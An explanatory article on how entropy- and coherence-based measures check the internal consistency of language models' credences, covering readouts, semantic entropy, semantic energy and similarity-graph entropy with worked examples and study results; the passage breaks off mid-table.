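# Entropy and coherence measures for the internal consistency of an AI system's beliefs

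## What is measured when an AI system's beliefs are checked for consistency

A consistency check compares an AI system's answers with one another instead of with the correct answers. The two main measures are entropy and incoherence. Entropy measures how much the answers vary when the system is asked the same question many times. Incoherence measures how far the probabilities it gives to related statements depart from the rules of probability. For example, a system that gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain has made a mistake whether or not it rains, because the two should add up to 100%. Researchers apply both measures mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

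### Why anyone wants a check without correct answers

Machine-learning researchers usually test an AI system with a set of questions and an answer key. They call the answers in the key "labels", and these are often hard to obtain.

Labels sometimes arrive late. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, so that a forecaster can be scored years before the events. Sometimes labels cost too much. *EuroExec* (2026), a comparison of language models with expert judgment on executive decisions, had an ideal answer from an expert for only 33 of its 413 questions. In other cases no label will ever exist. For example, a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that person would have offended again if released.

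Another problem arises when a system knows more than its examiners. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what many safety experiments together imply about a new AI system. On such tasks, a reviewer's approval is poor evidence that the answer is right.

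Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking whether a system's answers relate to each other as they must, which an examiner may be able to do without knowing the true answers. For example, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The researchers used this approach to test Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A beginner can see that rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling does not change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

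An inconsistency proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check proves much less, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) found that 60% of all wrong answers to the financial questions it examined were highly consistent.

### Credences and three ways of reading them

Comparing beliefs requires numbers, such as credences. A credence is the probability that a system assigns to a statement, as far as it can be inferred from the system's outputs or internal states. The probabilities that a language model computes as it writes are different because they apply to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, rather than to a statement that could be true or false. Getting a credence from the model therefore requires a procedure, called a readout. *On the attribution of confidence to large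 language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains the three common readouts using the example statement that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

- **Stated number.** The examiner asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If the model writes "75%", the credence is 0.75.
- **Token probability.** The examiner asks whether the statement is true or false and looks up the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token.
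- **Share of samples.** The examiner asks who directed the film 100 times. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the credence is about 0.95.

Each of these readouts has complications. A model samples its words at random according to their probabilities, so a stated number is only one of several it could have given. The token readout has to account for different forms of assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and for refusals to answer. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add up the probabilities of all forms of assent and divide by the total for assent and dissent together. If assent gets 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Keeling and Street object to this kind of formula because it discards replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement.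 They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question can also change the result.

The readouts can give different credences, so any result about "the model's credence" is about the credence under a particular readout.

### The sampling faithfulness assumption

Treating the share of samples that give an answer as the model's credence in that answer requires an assumption that most users of the method don't state. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call it sampling faithfulness. It holds that, at the temperature used for the test, the distribution of the model's sampled answers, grouped by meaning, equals its credences. In symbols, g = c, where g(answer) is the chance that a sample gives the answer and c(answer) is the credence that the answer is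 correct. The two differ in kind because the randomness in g comes from how words are sampled, while c is meant to express uncertainty about the world.

Sampling faithfulness is a substantive assumption because the sampling probabilities depend on temperature, a setting the user chooses that sharpens or flattens them. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the one-token answers "Fincher" and "Tarantino" with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares both and rescales them, which gives 0.64/0.68 = 0.94 and 0.04/0.68 = 0.06. At temperature 2, it takes square roots instead, which gives 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. The model has learned nothing between these settings, so sampling faithfulness can hold at one temperature at most, unless the answers are equally probable or one has probability 1.

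Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, the usual value in training, with no truncation of unlikely words, as the least arbitrary choice. They point out that even with these settings, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the shares track credences. Stated numbers and token probabilities depend on the model reporting its own state accurately rather than on sampling faithfulness, and that assumption is at least as demanding.

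### Entropy, relative entropy, coherence and calibration

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For shares of 0.8 and 0.2, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.179 + 0.322 = 0.50 nats. Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer. With two possible answers it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats, which it reaches at 0.5 and 0.5.

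Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another distribution q over the same answers:

D(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the relative entropy is D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and q changes the result to 0.193 nats, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense.

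A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Credences of 0.3 in "it will rain" and 0.4 in "it will rain and be windy" are incoherent, because every case of rain with wind is a case of rain and so can't be more probable than rain. Paleka and colleagues list ten rules of this sort. The simplest is that the credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

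A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the statements are true. If it gives 70% to each of 100 statements and 70 of them are true, it is calibrated on those statements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that measuring calibration requires a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for every answer. Consistency checks don't need those judgments, and experiments are needed to determine how much coherence reveals about calibration. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a system's confidence helps distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Matta and colleagues give the example of a system that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

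### Spread and coherence come apart

Entropy and coherence are different properties, though people often treat both as consistency. Two pairs of credences show the difference. Let A be any statement, and let each credence define a distribution over "true" and "false".

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Entropy of each | Sum of credences | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 nats | 1.00 | yes |
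| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 nats | 1.98 | no |

A system that assigns a credence of 0.5 to both A and not-A has the maximum entropy for two answers, but its credences are perfectly coherent, because they add up to 1. A system that assigns 0.99 to both has an entropy of −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats on each statement, about a twelfth of the maximum, so it looks confident by that measure. But its credences add up to 1.98 instead of 1, which is close to the most incoherent a pair can be, and anyone who bet against it at its own odds could make it lose for certain (a Dutch book).

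A model that agreed with whatever a question suggested would say yes 99 times out of 100 when asked whether A is true, and just as often when asked whether A is false. Each batch of answers would look stable, and sampling more answers to only one of the questions could not expose the inconsistency, because the shares of the different answers within a batch always sum to 1. The examiner can find it only by asking both questions and comparing the results. A test of coherence therefore always depends on a question set, the list of statements chosen for testing the system.

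### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Calling the second system faulty assumes that its credences should be coherent. A library isn't faulty for holding books that contradict each other, and a language model learns from a similar collection of texts. Hofweber and colleagues address this difficulty, and their answer depends on how developers trained the model.

Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. It is a mistake to believe falsely that one is the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no internal states with that standard, because its states succeed whenever they help to predict the text, true or not. Since the text is full of contradictions, a good model of it may well be contradictory too. The norms of rationality do not apply to such a model, so it is neither rational nor irrational.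 If developers then reward truthful answers, as they can when they train a model on human ratings, its internal states acquire truth as part of their purpose and can count as beliefs.

The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every possible case. Hofweber and colleagues measure closeness with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. Whichever of A and not-A is true, credences of 0.99 in both score 0.01² + 0.99² ≈ 0.98, while credences of 0.5 in both score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A system that aims at truth therefore has no reason to keep the first pair, since the second is certain to score better.

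The theorem is secure, but the argument also depends on the doubtful claim that training gives internal states a new purpose. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. They also restrict their account to "revealed belief", the belief a model shows in its answers to questions, so the account fails for a model that has learned to lie. If a model trained for truth turns out to be incoherent, it may have lapsed in rationality or accurately memorized contradictory text, and it is hard to distinguish these with current tests.

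Other philosophers deny that a language model's outputs express beliefs at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what words mean on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. Whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which the speaker meant. On their view, language models have no such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning and therefore express no beliefs. Even if the outputs are meaningful, the model may not believe what they say. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use the example of a pupil who reads "It is raining" from a worksheet. She need not believe it, though asserting the same words would commit her to it. A model's "75%" might be more like the pupil's reading than like an assertion.

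Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider a related objection, that a language model only predicts text and so cannot believe anything. They reply that a system's goal is different from the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether a language model also tracks the truth therefore has to be investigated. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. Since coherence is only one of these, coherent answers alone would not show that a model has beliefs.

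The most direct evidence is behavioural. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments). They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one number per case, read as a degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict responses they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It did much worse for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other responses, which somewhat weakens Keeling and Street's doubts about stated numbers.

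A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the inferred number is a belief, as Smolin and Wilder themselves say. This dispute matters less for measuring inconsistency than for diagnosing its source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs, and a person who relies on 60% for rain and 60% for no rain is relying on at least one bad number, whatever is happening inside the model. Matta and colleagues observe that a violation means the model's credences are incoherent, the readout does not match them, or both. Either failure makes the numbers unfit for use as probabilities, but only incoherent credences would be a fault in the model's beliefs.

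### The kinds of measure and their inputs

The measures differ first in the data an examiner must supply. Some need only repeated answers to one question, while others need credences for a whole set of questions. In measures of mutual support, "coherence" means how strongly statements support each other, rather than whether their probabilities fit together.

| Measure | Input |
|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings (semantic entropy) | Repeated answers to one question, grouped by meaning |
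| Entropy of a similarity graph | Repeated answers, with a score for how alike each pair is |
| Entropy over a network of beliefs | Many statements, with weights for how well they fit together or conflict |
| Distance from coherent probabilities | Credences in several events, and the logical relations between the events |
| Relative-entropy inconsistency | Linked probability judgments, such as the chance of rain and the chance of delays given rain |
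| Mutual support | A probability distribution over a set of statements |

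## Entropy over the meanings of repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. An examiner asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. The entropy is near zero when the model keeps giving the same answer, even in different words, and high when its answers conflict.

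Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a large test of it in *Nature* in 2024, titled *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a false or unfounded statement by a language model.

### Why the answers need grouping

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and many sequences can express the same fact. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". Entropy computed over exact wordings treats these as three different answers, so it comes out high even though all three state the same fact.

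Farquhar and colleagues call this the naive entropy. One of their test questions asked which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation and manufacturing plants. The model answered "industrial" each time but worded the sentence differently, so the naive entropy wrongly marked the answer as unreliable, while semantic entropy did not.

### The calculation, step by step

**Sampling.** Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question at temperature 1, varying only the random seed. At each step they restrict the model to its 50 most probable tokens, and then to the most probable of those that together hold 90% of the probability. This removes unlikely tokens, so the sampling distribution differs slightly from the untruncated one that Keeling and Street prefer.

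**Grouping.** Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. Each answer is read in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as replies to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model judges entailment. The *Nature* study used GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters. A program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group when it finds no match.

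Requiring entailment in both directions separates answers that agree when one is more specific than the other. "BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998" entails that the launch was in 1998, but "in 1998" does not entail the exact day. Putting these two answers in separate groups raises the entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues report this case as a false alarm. Whether a day and a year count as the same answer depends on what the person asking wants to know.

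**Estimating the group probabilities.** The simplest estimate of each group's probability is its share of the answers. Suppose an examiner asks ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Seven answers are the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, two are KRAS G12D, and one is a different protein, EGFR.

| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
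| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.80 nats. It would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for three groups of equal size, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for ten different answers.

The other way to estimate the group probabilities is to use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. To keep long answers from dominating the result, Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 then scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 instead of 0.36. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it works reasonably well in practice.

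The method then adds up the scores of the answers in each group. Suppose three sampled answers have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first two mean the same thing. The group totals are 1.1 and 0.4. These add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so the method divides each by 1.5 to get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The entropy is 0.58 nats. Counting the answers instead would give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64 nats.

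The count version needs only the text of the answers, so an examiner can apply it to a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. In the *Nature* study, it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

The 0.80 nats is the entropy of the model's credences only if sampling faithfulness holds. Semantic entropy can help catch errors without that assumption, as long as the model gets high-entropy questions wrong more often than low-entropy ones, which is what the experiments test.

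### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, a kind of hallucination in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. For example, if a model given identical instructions correctly answers KRAS G12C on one run and then answers KRAS G12D on the next, the second answer is a confabulation. The researchers exclude errors that a model learned from its training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

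The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google Search queries (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). Each test used 400 questions. SQuAD normally comes with passages that contain the answers, but they withheld all such passages because models given them made too few mistakes to study.

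They judged each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers and some solved examples, and rates its best answer as true or false | 0.698 |
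| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The means cover all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Unlike P(True) and embedding regression, it used no correct answers. Embedding regression also lost accuracy when the researchers trained it on one dataset and applied it to another, which is the usual situation for a deployed system. P(True) improved with model size, and the researchers expected it to become more competitive as models grew.

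Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person can differ without disagreeing, for example if one describes the person's family and the other their profession. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Its accuracy advantage lasted until the system was refusing the most doubtful 20% of claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead.

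The AUROC figures count every wrong answer as an error, including consistent ones, which the method was not designed to detect. The researchers therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total, because a method built for them beat methods that can also detect other kinds. That inference was reasonable for the models of 2023 but may not hold for later ones, and the measure's usefulness depends on arbitrary errors being common.

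### A wrong answer repeated every time

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero, and so does a model that names Canberra ten times, so no entropy cutoff can separate the wrong answer from the right one.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, measured how often this happens on seven sets of tasks, including answering ambiguous trivia questions, answering questions about finance, reading handwritten cheques, and summarising invented financial reports full of similar names and figures. The share of wrongly answered questions whose repeated answers formed a single group ranged from 39% for the ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) to 99% for the financial summaries. Semantic entropy performed correspondingly badly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven tasks,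 and on four of them it was within 0.02 of 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

The 99% probably overstates the problem for the method as Farquhar and colleagues designed it. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content) were similar enough, rather than checking entailment. Two summaries that differ in one company name or one figure contradict each other, but their embeddings are nearly the same. There is some evidence that such differences were lost. A graph version of the measure, which uses the degrees of similarity directly without forming groups, reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, where semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping erased. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, however, the graph version scored only 0.47 on the same task, so finer distinctions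 do not always help.

A person who sees ten matching answers needs a different number, which is the chance that they are all wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, provide figures for two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on English trivia and on a Chinese test of factual knowledge (Chinese SimpleQA). When all sampled answers agreed, the following shares were wrong:

| Model | English trivia | Chinese factual questions |
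|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 44% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 14% | 23% |

Agreement is thus evidence of correctness, but its strength depends on the model and the subject. In the worst of these cases, agreement predicts correctness barely better than chance.

The measure does worst on questions that invite a common misconception, such as the 817 in TruthfulQA. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the four models they compared. A model asserts the popular mistake with confidence on these questions, so its output shows how strongly it favours the answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. P(True) was also weak, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64 for the same four models. Model output was much more informative on ordinary science and common-sense questions,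 where P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B.

TruthfulQA is an extreme case because it was built from questions that people tend to get wrong. The figures from Ma and colleagues are more informative about everyday use because they come from ordinary factual questions.

### Certain and wrong, despite knowing the answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for cases in which a model can give the right answer but gives a wrong one with certainty. If such cases exist, a model can repeat an error for reasons other than having learned something false or never having learned the truth.

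They first asked each model a trivia question six times and counted the fact as known only if all six answers were correct. Then they asked the same question after a different opening, such as a polite request for help with a tricky question. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but named the Arctic fox when the question followed an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With the different openings, models got between 4% and 14% of known facts wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the opening.

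The researchers measured certainty in these errors in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Balancing the sample made it harder for an error to count as certain, but 9% to 43% of the errors still did. By semantic entropy, 11% of Mistral-7B's errors counted as certain on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the rates were 23% and 31%.

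These percentages are not directly comparable with the single-group shares above. "Certain" here means on the confident side of a fitted threshold, which need not be zero. Simhi and colleagues also compute semantic entropy as the average of −ln p over the groups, without weighting each group by its probability. For the split of 7, 2 and 1, this gives 1.42 instead of 0.80.

Simhi and colleagues repeated the semantic-entropy test at temperature 0.5 and found similar results, so errors made with certainty do not depend on the choice of temperature 1. The temperature could have produced the original result because entropy depends on it. For three one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats.

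Raising the temperature does not reliably reveal the hidden uncertainty either. When Pawar and colleagues raised it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped only from 89% to 79%. As the temperature went from 0.5 to 1.2, their best combined detector improved on HotpotQA, but its AUROC on the ambiguous questions fell from 0.70 to 0.46.

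Rewording a question may expose more errors than changing the temperature. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a model made under different prompt openings, measuring certainty by semantic entropy. Of the questions that produced such an error under at least one of two openings, only 13% to 27% did so under both. This is two to four times the overlap they found among errors picked at random, so the high-certainty errors are more than noise, but most of them still appeared under only one opening. An examiner who samples ten answers to a single wording would miss these errors, and could catch some of them by varying the wording. Farquhar and colleagues had already suggested rephrasing as an extension of their method, comparing it to cross-examination.

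Some wrong answers persist however the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions, using many paraphrases and several instructions and sampling settings. Of the wrong answers, 62% became correct under at least one variation and 36% stayed wrong under all of them. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once.

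Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording corrects. This is confusing because the *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues used the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that changes with the random seed, and Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. A model that gives ten different wrong names, whatever the wording, meets both definitions, and semantic entropy would easily detect it.

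This overlap may explain a puzzling result from Kim and colleagues, who tested seven detectors that rely on some sign of uncertainty, three of which compare the meanings of several answers. The detectors missed nearly the same share of persistent errors (34%) as of correctable ones (36%). A gap appeared when the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Most of the persistent errors then became admissions of ignorance, and their share fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed 50% of those that remained. The seven methods differed widely, but the direction of the average makes sense, because the invitation removes the cases in which the model had some sign of doubt to show and leaves those in which it had none.

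Developers increasingly train models to decline questions they cannot answer. If this training succeeds, most remaining errors will be confident ones, and the output will contain fewer signs that something is wrong.

### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues propose keeping the groups but replacing the entropy. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but discards the logits' overall size. For a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0 (0.88 and 0.12). Earlier research on other neural networks had found higher logits on inputs that resemble the training data, so the discarded size might indicate whether the model has learned enough about a subject.

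The score borrows its name from physics, where a state of low energy is a stable one. The energy of a token is its logit with the sign reversed. To score an answer, the method averages the energies of its tokens, adds up these averages for all the answers in the same group, and divides by the total number of samples:

U = −(1/n) × (sum of the average logits of the answers in the group)

Suppose all five answers to a question agree and their average logit is 20. Then U = −(1/5) × 100 = −20. If all five answers to another question agree but their average logit is 12, U = −12, which indicates more uncertainty. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. U also depends on how many answers agree. If only three of five agree and the average logit of those three is 20, U = −(1/5) × 60 = −12.

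In the experiments, semantic energy raised the AUROC over all questions by 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points. The largest gain was from 75.1% to 81.0%, for ERNIE on English trivia. The more interesting test used only the questions on which all answers agreed, where semantic entropy must have an AUROC of exactly 50%.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese factual questions | 50.0% | 66.7% |
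| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese factual questions | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English trivia | 50.0% | 65.8% |

The logits hold some information that the group shares lack. But an AUROC of 66.7% means the score puts a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order one time in three, so using the logits reduces the blind spot without removing it. The comparison also included only one rival method, semantic entropy.

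The theory behind the score is also weak. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nothing in training directly makes the overall level of the logits meaningful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, but suppose that they behave like energies as a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize a network. A model trained differently might not show this effect. The method also needs access to the logits, which providers of commercial models seldom release.

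### Adding the uncertainty of single tokens

Many commercial services reveal the probabilities of the tokens a model chose, sometimes with those of a few alternatives. Pawar and colleagues based their scores on these probabilities. The simplest score, TopK, takes the entropy over the most probable candidates for each token, averages it over all tokens and answers, and adds the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities.

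Token probabilities can show uncertainty that does not appear in ten sampled answers. Suppose the decisive word of an answer, such as a year, has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1. All ten samples will contain the same year about 35% of the time, and semantic entropy will then be zero. The entropy at that token is 0.33 nats regardless of which answers are sampled. If the decisive word has a probability of 0.999, however, the token entropy is also close to zero, and neither measure reveals a mistake.

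The results are consistent with this. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, the typical TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven tasks. Yet 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, scored lower than the typical right answer. For GPT-5.4, TopK raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.72 on financial knowledge and from 0.50 to 0.81 on handwritten cheques, but the AUROC reached only 0.56 on the financial summaries. With GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC fell to 0.45 on SQuAD, which is worse than guessing.

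Pawar and colleagues also tested CoCoA, an existing method that multiplies the improbability of an answer by its average difference in meaning from the other samples. It performed best on the ambiguous questions. But when all the samples are identical, the product is zero however improbable the answer was, so CoCoA, like semantic entropy, cannot detect uncertainty in that case.

Their most dependable method, called Stacked, is a classifier that learns from the semantic and token measures together. It was first or joint first in 11 of 26 comparisons, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. On every dataset, though, the leading method's statistical uncertainty overlapped with that of at least one competitor. Stacked also needs labelled answers from the same field to train on, and an examiner who has those labels no longer depends on a consistency check.

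The same condition applies to detectors that read a model's internal states. On TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60, Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal states and reached 0.80 to 0.94 for the same four models. The internal states therefore contained some information about the truth of the misconceptions that the models' answers did not reveal. However, the classifiers judged answers that the researchers had supplied, not answers that the models wrote. They also transferred badly, averaging between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets when trained on TruthfulQA alone. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models in the comparison, but required still more labels.

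## Entropy of a similarity graph of answers

In a similarity graph, each node is one of a model's repeated answers to the same question, and each link is weighted by how close two answers are in meaning. Like semantic entropy, the graph's entropy is low when the answers agree and high when they differ in meaning, but it also accounts for partial agreement between answers. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the version that most later work builds on.

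### What grouping discards

Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same group or in different groups. Nikitin and colleagues point out that this separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". A model that switches between two closely related answers therefore gets the same score as one that switches between two unrelated answers.

The groups can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose an entailment model matches answer B with both A and C, but not A with C. The grouping program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. If it starts with B, all three answers go in one group and the entropy is zero. If it starts with A, answer C gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64 nats. A graph avoids this problem because it keeps all three comparisons.

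### Von Neumann entropy

To get an entropy from a graph, an examiner first writes the similarities in a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each of the N answers. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, and dividing the whole table by N makes the diagonal add up to 1. Every such table has N characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues. They also add up to 1, and if none of them is negative, they can take the place of the group shares in the entropy formula:

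H = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)

This entropy is the von Neumann entropy from quantum mechanics. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers (s = 1) give 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. Half-similar answers (s = 0.5) give 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56 nats.

If the answers fall into groups, with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. Ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 have eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80 nats, which equals their semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues proved that the von Neumann entropy can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. It also has the same main weakness as semantic entropy, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

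### Building the table

Kernel Language Entropy first uses an entailment model, DeBERTa, to label every pair of answers in both directions. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the sum of the two scores is the weight of the link between the answers. Two paraphrases therefore get a weight of 2, two answers that neither imply nor exclude each other get 1, and two contradictory answers get 0.

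These weights cannot go straight into the entropy formula, because a table of raw weights may have negative eigenvalues, which have no logarithm. The method therefore computes the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is the table of weights and D is a diagonal table with each answer's total weight. From this it computes the heat kernel:

K = exp(−tL)

The heat kernel is named after the way heat spreads. If someone placed one unit of heat on answer i and let it spread along the links for a time t, the entry Kᵢⱼ would be the amount that reached answer j. More heat passes between answers that have strong links or many indirect routes between them. The last step divides each entry by √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ) and then by N, which makes every diagonal entry 1/N.

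Take three answers, the first two joined by a link of weight 1 and the third isolated. The Laplacian is

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
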